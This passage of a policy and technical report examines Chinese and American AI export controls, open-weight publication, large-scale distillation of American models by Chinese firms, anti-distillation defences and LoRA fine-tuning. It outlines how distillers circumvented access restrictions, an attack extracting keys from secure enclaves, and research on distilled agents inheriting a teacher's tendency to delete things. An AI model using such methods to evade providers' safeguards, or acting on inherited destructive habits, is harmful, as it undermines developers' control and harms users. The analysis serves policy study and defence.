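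Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, praises these figures for sparing companies from guessing what the regulator wants. That is fair for operations and parameters, which a company can work out before training. It is less fair for the ranking, because a company cannot know its rank until it has seen what its rivals release, and it may drop out of the top ten a month later.

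The draft also controls the export of some models because of their training data, regardless of the models' size. It prohibits the export of models trained on what China classes as core data and restricts the export of those trained on important data, a less sensitive class.

Rong names three Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The exemption for public technology does not cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has not published it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The exemption covers it because DeepSeek has already published its complete weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

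Agents have separate entries, so a company might be free to export a model but still need a licence for the software that lets the model plan and use tools. Any one of the following abilities would be enough to restrict that software.

| Ability | Threshold in the draft, as Rong reports it |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success in the steps |
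| Teamwork | Coordinates 60 or more agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent needs, with at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Handles 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more kinds |

Percentages like these depend heavily on the tasks the tester picks. An agent that completes 95 per cent of travel bookings might fail at half of its bookkeeping tasks, and its maker would prefer to report whichever figure avoids a licence. Yuyuan Tantian says companies now mostly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

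Another entry covers systems that make fast decisions in changing conditions. The criteria include controlling at least ten units, responding within 200 milliseconds and beating 90 per cent of humans at standard games. Rong thinks the entry could apply to the decision engines behind the game-playing AI of companies such as Tencent and NetEase, although the companies could still sell the games abroad. An agent that would otherwise need a licence cannot be exported at all if it is specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

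One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it exports any technology in the draft, and this includes exports that it had begun but not finished by then. The duty applies if the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, or if the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. The Ministry of Commerce can add other cases. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, and reports who will receive it, where, for what purpose and for roughly how much money. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had both registered and gone on to publish models and license them abroad by 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported. Registration therefore cost them six days at most. (As *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people abroad were already using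 DeepSeek's models.)

China's position on remote access is almost the reverse of Lutnick's. In written answers to journalists, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Deploying restricted technology locally abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or software as a service does not. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the authorities were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The government seems to have considered a control more like the American one and, at least for now, left it out.

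The ministry also excludes lightweight deployment on a user's own device, an exclusion that does not fit its central question very well. A small model on a phone in Jakarta is a file of weights that has left China, and the phone's owner may be able to keep it. The ministry probably thinks of the model as a product, since it says products made with controlled technology fall outside the catalogue. A model small enough for a phone is also usually much weaker than the one its developer started from.

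### A copy abroad that the customer cannot open

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has an unpublished model that meets the Chinese thresholds, and a chain of hospitals in Jakarta wants to use it. If the company processes the hospitals' requests in Hangzhou, it exports no restricted technology. But the hospitals don't want to send their patients' records to China, so they ask for a copy of the model closer to Jakarta.

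The company could put a copy of the model in its own data centre in Jakarta. The weights would then be abroad, but only on the company's own machines. The ministry counts this as local deployment, but it offers an automatic licence when a Chinese company uses its own cloud abroad, and says the company can in practice export almost as soon as it files. The hospitals would still use only an API, so the service would involve one export, from the company to itself, and none to the hospitals.

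American law would treat the file the same way, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) count any transmission out of the country as an export, no matter who owns the server. British law depends instead on who the recipient is, so it might not require a licence if only the company's staff in Britain could open the copy.

The Chinese approach seems the most sensible for this case. The hospitals depend on the company as much as they did before, so there is little reason to treat them as having received the model. Moving the weights does create new ways for the company to lose control of them. An Indonesian court could order the company to hand them over, the police could seize the machines, and thieves could break into a second building. A licence for moving the weights is the right place to consider these risks, although an automatic licence does little more than notify the ministry.

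The hospitals might instead want the model on their own servers. The company could encrypt the weights and require chips with a protected area that decrypts and runs the model without letting the machine's owner read the weights. Before the company sends a key, the chip provides a signed statement of what software it is running. If the company stops renewing the key, the copy becomes unusable. This is the locked local copy described in structured-access proposals, with the lock enforced by hardware.

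It is unclear whether an American company that sent encrypted weights to a foreign customer's chips abroad would have exported its model. The EAR's exclusion for encrypted files could cover the transfer itself, but the customer's chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. The company could argue that nobody abroad ever sees the weights. BIS could answer that a usable copy is running on a foreign customer's machine, whether or not anyone can see it.

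BIS's side of this argument depends on the lock being weak, and current locks are not very strong. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to the memory inside the machine. The attack requires physical access, which a hospital has to a server in its own basement.

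The Chinese ministry does not mention encryption. It offers automatic licences where the risk is relatively controllable, and gives the company's own overseas cloud as an example. The company in Hangzhou could argue that strong encryption also controls the risk, but that argument would be harder to win because somebody else owns the machine.

The company could also license the model to a subsidiary in Singapore and let the subsidiary serve the hospitals. Both countries' rules apply to this transfer, even though it looks easy to reverse because the parent owns the subsidiary. Under the EAR, sending an item to one's own foreign subsidiary is an export like any other, and a Chinese company that licenses listed technology for use abroad has to register. This seems justified, because the subsidiary holds a working copy of the model, has to obey Singapore's courts, and can be sold.

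Rong traces the Chinese rules partly to a sale of this kind. Manus, a start-up whose founders had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus said it would remain independent. The new rules require a company to register before its listed technology passes to a foreign owner, so the ministry would learn of such a deal before it went through.

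### Why published weights escape

The company in Hangzhou could also publish the weights. The hospitals could then run the model themselves, and so could anyone else with enough chips, including people the ministry would have refused a licence.

American rules hardly restrict the publication of model weights. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified software and technology generally fall outside the regulations once someone has made them public without restricting their further circulation. If BIS had enforced 4E091, an American company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a hospital in Jakarta, but not to publish them.

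China's draft is stricter. It does not cover weights that a developer has already published, but it treats publishing a restricted model for the first time as an export that needs a licence. The ministry promises to grant that licence automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, because the ministry will see each restricted release before it happens and could block one simply by ending automatic approval. BIS has no comparable step at which it could refuse a release.

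In the United States, one reason for exempting publication is freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Requiring a licence to publish is also a prior restraint, meaning that the government decides in advance whether somebody may speak, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

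This argument is weaker for weights than for source code, since nobody learns a programmer's ideas by reading billions of numbers. Since 2020, BIS has also restricted the online posting of certain files for making guns if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly. Weights are similar in that a machine uses them and people don't read them. But a gun file has one use, whereas people use weights to write, do research and study the model itself. A court could reasonably decide either way.

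A more practical reason is that nobody can recall published weights. Once thousands of people have a file, a ban mostly burdens those who obey it. This supports leaving old releases alone but not exempting new ones, because if a mistake is permanent, there is more reason to examine the model before the developer uploads it. The Chinese draft is more consistent on this point than the American rule, at least if the ministry examines the filings.

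Published weights also benefit many people no government is worried about. Researchers can study how a model works inside, which few of them can do through an API. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep its records in the building, and no foreign government can switch the model off, a protection that Legion's developers in Canada lacked in June.

Companies that publish weights also benefit. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing power. By publishing the weights, it could let other companies serve the model on their own chips. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Chinese companies cannot accumulate advanced chips as American ones do, so they release models and let developers around the world improve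 them, which partly offsets American chip controls.

That benefit to China is also an objection to the American exemption. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's open-weight model Llama and its architecture. The United States had started restricting sales of its most powerful AI chips to China in 2022, yet Meta then gave Chinese developers a model trained on a great many such chips without needing anyone's permission. A control that stops the chips but lets the finished model through is hard to defend as a way of keeping capability from a rival.

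Defenders of the exemption in section 734.7 would answer that Llama was not dangerous, and that American researchers and businesses gained more from it than China's laboratories did. They may well be right about Llama, but the exemption does not depend on what a model can do, and the results could be different for a model with other abilities.

### Marginal risk

People disagree about open weights mostly because they differ on how much a published model adds to what its users could already do. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that developers might soon build models too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Openness tends to make ordinary software safer, because people who find a flaw can repair it for everyone. Seger and colleagues doubted this would hold for highly capable models, whose flaws are harder to repair. They suggested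 pursuing the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside auditors access to models and letting more people influence how a company develops them.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that much of the evidence for the dangers of open models lacked a comparison with existing technology. They asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing technology. If a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, for instance, researchers also have to check whether a search engine explains it just as well. A full estimate covers the threat, the harm people already do without open models, the existing defences, the risk the model adds, whether defenders could cope with that added risk, and the assumptions made.

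Most of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed had skipped some of this. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had clearly made it easier to produce sexual images of people without their consent, but they found little added risk from the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. Their view on software flaws was reasonable in 2024, before any model could hack nearly as well as Mythos.

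The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, also assessed marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. The administration's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 does not cover them.

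Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already online, almost every release will look harmless. Suppose each new model makes attackers 3 per cent more successful than the one before. Few developers would withhold a model over that, yet after ten releases attackers are about a third more successful. Comparing with a world without open models shows the whole increase, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to release the eleventh model, because withholding it would not undo the first ten.

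Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since anyone with the weights could try the same. The retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it added only slightly to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because it wanted to publish the model, but few developers have tested their models as harshly.

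Some safeguards may also survive publication. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's data before training it. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, because a model needs to know a lot about software to program well.

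By 2026 people were also arguing about who should control the best models. According to Scientific American, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate, and described that outcome as "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI has an interest in the matter because it sells access to hosted models. Moonshot also has an interest, in giving its weights away.

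Yuyuan Tantian argues instead that publishing weights lets research institutes and governments everywhere test models for danger without relying on the few leading companies, because testing a model costs far less than training one. This is a good argument against the view that only those companies can judge what is safe. But a tester who finds a serious fault in a published model cannot correct the copies people already have.

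Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model for cyberattacks. Webster adds that people have predicted a Chinese crackdown on these models since DeepSeek published a capable reasoning model in January 2025. Chinese developers have kept releasing them, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping again called for China to encourage open source.

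So far, the marginal risk from the hacking abilities that prompted the June order seems fairly small. Foreigners could apparently get the same help from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so losing Fable denied them little. This does not hold for the stronger abilities that Fable's safeguards were still blocking. AsiaOne reports that Mythos has worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

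If one of these Chinese companies succeeds and wants to publish its model, the added risk could be large by any comparison. An American company could publish such a model without a licence, but whether the Chinese company could do so would depend on how the ministry classifies the model. The draft prohibits the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts technology that helps find vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model might do both, along with ordinary tasks such as writing letters and booking flights, and the ministry has not explained whether that makes it one of the listed technologies. The company cannot publish a prohibited model at all, but for a model that is only restricted, it can file a form and upload the weights almost immediately.

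## Distillation: building a substitute from a model's answers

Even if a developer never releases its model's weights, customers can copy some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. If distillation works, a customer whose access to the teacher could be revoked ends up with a student that no provider can switch off.

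Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil somebody else's model against its owner's terms.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

If the people training the student can see the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, they adjust the student's weights until its probabilities match. They usually measure the mismatch with a quantity called cross-entropy:

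*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to token *i*, *q*ᵢ is the probability the student gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *L* is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the total of *L* over every position in the text.

Suppose the program for the developer in Toronto has reached "for invoice in", and only three tokens could plausibly follow. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each token up or down.

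| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push if the probabilities are visible | Push if the teacher returns only the word "invoices" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoices | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| payments | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| rows | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

When the teacher's probabilities are visible, the loss is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 1.20, or about 1.00, and a perfect match would reduce it to 0.75. Training pushes each token's probability up or down according to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the student learns that "payments" is a reasonable alternative and "rows" is not. Trainers often soften the probabilities first, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces to work on image classification in 2015. A "temperature" of 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, giving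 the less likely tokens more weight.

Most customers of a hosted model get only its text. Trainers working from text treat each token the teacher wrote as the right answer, and the loss is −ln *q* for that token, here −ln 0.40, or 0.92. This training signal is cruder, because it pushes "payments" down as hard as "rows". But another run of the same prompt might produce "payments", and over many runs the pushes average out to exactly those in the fourth column. Text therefore conveys the same information as the probabilities, but it takes more answers to do so.

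### From exchanges to a training set

The size of the training set in tokens is the number of exchanges multiplied by the share worth keeping and the average length of an answer. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June 2026 letter to US lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba. If half of those exchanges gave a usable answer of 1,000 tokens, the set would hold 14.4 billion tokens. Both assumptions are guesses, and answers with long reasoning could make the set ten times larger.

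That is a small fraction of the text used to train a large model. A student that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train on 14.4 billion tokens, by the formula for estimating training operations. Training the same model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴, roughly two thousand times as many. Distillation at this scale improves a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't replace the original training or remove the need for chips.

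### How much ability passes

Early imitations were less capable than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters found the models competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had learned its style and closed little or none of the gap with its ability on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

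Two years later, students started from a much higher level and could learn from answers that included the teacher's reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the student improved from 8 correct answers to 15, closing seven tenths of the gap with the teacher, which got 18. The test was small, though, and competition mathematics is a narrow skill. The researchers thought that the student already had most of the ability from its initial training and that the examples brought it out.

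Chinese researchers have described similar projects openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, reports that in 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team had another OpenAI model translate them and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training a larger Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

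The reasoning seems to be the most valuable part of an answer. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. According to Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the results, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8. The report gives no score from before the training, so it doesn't show how much either student improved overall.

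*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" because a student can match the teacher on the main test and still lose abilities that nobody measured. Some traits transfer better than others. In experiments for *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher's knowledge of test questions reached the student even through unrelated text. Hidden triggers that made the teacher refuse a request transferred only weakly through text, but considerably better when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

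Students can also pick up habits their trainers did not want. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports on agents that learned from a teacher that tended to delete things. In one set-up, the students chose deletion 35.5 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent for the baseline, although repeated runs ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent.

Distillation produces a working substitute without recovering the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, often fewer and arranged differently, and its trainers may know nothing about how the teacher works inside. Extracting actual weights through an API is a separate kind of attack. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, but a single layer cannot answer questions on its own.

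### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of organised distillation. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI saw attempts to recreate its whole process for training models.

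Anthropic published the most detailed counts, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*. The two Alibaba figures below cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. The larger one comes from ThePrint's account of Anthropic's findings.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
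|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
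| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and several companies had Claude grade other models' work. The smallest counts could even have an innocent explanation, such as testing. A laboratory that runs thirty tests of 1,000 questions five times each makes 150,000 requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek's requests looked different from testing, because they asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

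In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) went further, accusing six firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' development and "not merely a supplement".

Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either teacher. Later versions of the DeepSeek models might explain some of this. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant data from Claude Fable 5. That is possible, but the public could use Fable for only about eighteen days before Moonshot made K3 available on 16 July, so the data can only have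 helped at the very end of K3's training.

Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that distillation is a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' use of American models.

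A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The firms do distil American models, as papers by their own researchers show, but how much they gain is much less clear. The harvested text is a tiny share of a model's training data, but *s1* shows that a small set used late in training can matter a great deal. Only the Chinese developers could settle the question, by training the same model with and without the American answers and comparing the results.

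### Whether every answer releases the model

The June order treated access to a model as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department was likely to defend the order by pointing to distillation. The department would argue that a rival can train a substitute on a model's answers, so receiving the answers amounts to receiving the model, and a provider therefore releases its model each time it answers a foreigner.

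Even if a million answers together transfer a model's capability, a single answer may not. The forty lines of code in Toronto, for example, are too few to train a model. Commerce could reply that the whole collection counts, but then there is no release until someone collects answers and trains a model on them, which very few customers do. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and a customer who could distil a model but never does seems to have even less than potential access.

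Another flaw in the argument is that a release has to reveal technology or source code, and a company that has trained an excellent student model still does not know the teacher's weights, its architecture or how its developer trained it. If enabling others to produce similar results counted as a release, a software firm would be releasing its source code whenever a foreign customer used its program to print a report, because a competitor could study enough reports to write a program that produces them.

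The same argument would make an answer to an American in Ohio a potential release too, since she could sell it or post it on a website. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers Commerce by comparing distillation with the reverse engineering of object code. A foreigner in the United States can receive object code without a deemed export. The comparison understates the case against Commerce in one respect, because someone with object code has the entire program and can run it, while someone with a model's answers has no part of the model. The deemed-export rule lets foreigners in the United States have a working capability so long as they do not learn how it works. It would be strange if the same rule covered a customer who has neither the capability nor knowledge of how it works.

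But the comparison fails in other respects. It doesn't help with customers abroad, since sending them object code is an export. It also depends on reverse engineering being laborious, and distillation often isn't. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) puts the cost of the API access an attacker needs at tens of dollars. And the rule explicitly excludes object code, so a court can infer little from that exclusion about things the rule does not mention.

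Commerce might do better with the much narrower theory that a set of a million selected answers is itself technology, because it is arguably information "necessary" for the development of the student model. This theory would cover someone who knowingly supplies a training set to a foreign laboratory, but not ordinary customers. Even then, most such transfers would not need a licence unless the recipient or the use raised concern, because the control list has had no entry for AI models since BIS removed its listing of weights.

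### When borrowed use becomes a lasting transfer

One answer transfers nothing lasting and 151 million may transfer a great deal, but the evidence does not support any single threshold between them. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 answers to make a good student better at competition mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues gave weak students many more answers, but those students learned little besides style. The number needed depends on the skill, on what the student could already do, and on whether the answers include reasoning.

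A limit on volume would also restrict legitimate users. An office of 500 staff who each send 40 requests a day makes 20,000 requests daily, or five million in a year of 250 working days. It would pass DeepSeek's first total in eight days. A threshold low enough to stop somebody from distilling one narrow skill would therefore restrict most businesses too.

A better test is what the customer can do after the provider cuts her off. If her student model can solve *new* problems of the same kind nearly as well as the teacher, she has gained a lasting ability. If she has only a folder of old answers, she has results that become a lasting ability when she trains a model on them. That training may happen months after the last exchange, on chips the provider never sees, so the provider can observe her collecting answers but not the transfer itself.

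Distillation transfers one skill as it stood in the teacher model on one date. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A developer who distilled a model in May gets none of the improvements in its September successor unless she distills that one too, and the provider can refuse her access when she tries.

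Someone who builds a substitute by distillation can share it with everyone. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic says that Zhipu targeted the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing its own. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of its model's ability came from those models, but the weights of Zhipu's model are now public and no American provider can revoke them.

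### Contracts, hidden reasoning and account limits

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, though OpenAI allows some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. These terms are the only measure aimed directly at what customers do with the answers. They give a provider a clear reason to close an account, but they are hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou that has already trained its model. They also don't bind non-customers who find the answers online.

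Providers can make a model's answers less useful for training a student model. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which in its own test lowered a student's programming score by almost nine points, to 71.8 per cent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reasoned well and then rewrote its reasoning so that students would learn less from it. This worked on two fairly capable students. When the model was instead told to reason unhelpfully, the students' accuracy stayed within 3 per cent of normal. Jiang tested several defences that alter outputs, such as paraphrasing, and found most of them ineffective.

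The three security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is risky because an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic altered answers this way when it launched Fable in June, but apologised within days and said it would instead visibly switch such requests to a weaker model.

By October Anthropic was more optimistic. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that figure refers to tokens of reasoning, not the number of answers. The measures include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, tighter limits for accounts that keep trying, and tens of thousands of bans. Xu reports that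 the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. With ten million legitimate requests a day, that could still be several thousand mistakes. Anthropic has charged customers for blocked requests since 24 September.

Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A competitor that does nothing to stop distillation keeps that revenue, and distillers can move to it. Zhipu did roughly this when Fable's safeguards got in its way, switching to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

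### Bills and executive measures

The US government has mostly made plans. In April the White House promised to share information with companies, help develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren was unimpressed, but he doubts that stronger measures would achieve much, because all sorts of people in China can buy access to American models on a large and profitable grey market. He thinks only something like the June order, which cut off everyone, would have stopped the distillers.

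Congress has considered at least two bills on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions to deter foreign companies from distillation. The Chinese site Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it, but it was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its adoption in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A bipartisan bill from October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China recommended penalizing those who extract capabilities illicitly.

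The most discussed penalty is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Uren writes that officials planned in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. As of mid-October, officials had not listed any company for distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

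Adding a company to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy chips but might do little to stop distillation. Zhipu was already on the list when it made its 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The list restricts exports, and under BIS's traditional view, a company in Beijing does not receive an export when it sends prompts to a server in California and gets back ordinary text.

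## Fine-tuning access and rented computing power

A company that has collected a million answers from somebody else's model can train a student model on them without owning any chips. It could pay for hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the provider adjusts its own model and usually keeps the result. It could also rent chips, train its own model with its own software, and copy the finished weights before the lease ends, so that it keeps the trained model.

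### A fine-tuning job

Suppose the developer in Toronto wants a hosted model to write code the way her firm does. She collects 500 old requests, pairs each with the code her colleagues approved, and uploads the file. The provider's software checks the format and may screen the examples for material that breaks the provider's rules. Some examples are usually set aside to check later whether the model has learned a style or only memorised the file.

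The training uses the same calculation as distillation from a teacher's text alone, except that here her colleagues are the teachers. The provider's training program goes through the file a few times, which may take minutes or hours. Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which, instead of supplying approved answers, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's attempts.

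When the job ends, the developer has sent 500 examples to the United States and received only a name for the adjusted model, which she can include in her requests.

### Low-rank adapters

A provider with thousands of fine-tuning customers would need an enormous amount of storage to keep a full copy of a large model for each. Many services instead train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021).

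Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*. With an adapter, the training program leaves *W* alone and learns two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to the original:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r*, called the rank, is small. The adapter has *r* × (*d* + *k*) weights, compared with *d* × *k* in *W*.

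For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 for that matrix has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights, or 1/256 as many. If a model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and the provider adapts four such matrices in each, the whole adapter has about 84 million weights, or 0.12 per cent as many as the model. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 168 megabytes and the model 140 gigabytes.

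The adapter is small because it can make only a limited kind of change. At rank 16, it can respond to 16 patterns in the numbers that reach a matrix and shift the output in 16 directions. This is often enough to teach a model a firm's coding style. The provider can keep one copy of the original model in memory and load the developer's adapter when her request arrives, then another customer's for the next request.

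### Who keeps the result

For closed models, the provider keeps the adapter. Customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's closed models or Google's Gemini through those companies' services could use the results but not download them. Even if the Toronto developer's contract reserves the adjusted model for her firm, she loses it if the provider closes her account. She also loses it when the provider retires the original model, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. She would still have her 500 examples and could use them to train another model.

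Giving her the adapter would not help her much, since she does not have the original model. It would also reveal a little about that model, because the shapes of the adapter's matrices would show how wide the model's layers are, and the number of matrices would suggest how many layers it has.

Some companies let customers download the results of fine-tuning. Together AI, an American company that hosts open-weight models, allows this for models fine-tuned on its machines. Tinker, a service launched in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, trains adapters for open-weight models and lets customers download them. In both cases the customer can also get the original model, so she can combine the two and run the result anywhere. These services therefore transfer a lasting ability, although most of it was already available to anyone who downloaded the original.

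Under American export law, the developer is in the same position as any other hosted customer if the adapter stays on the provider's server. Sending the file to her in Toronto is an export, but it would seldom need a licence now that BIS has removed its listing of model weights.

### What fine-tuning adds

A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance at a narrow skill. Muennighoff and colleagues brought out a model's ability in competition mathematics by training it on 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

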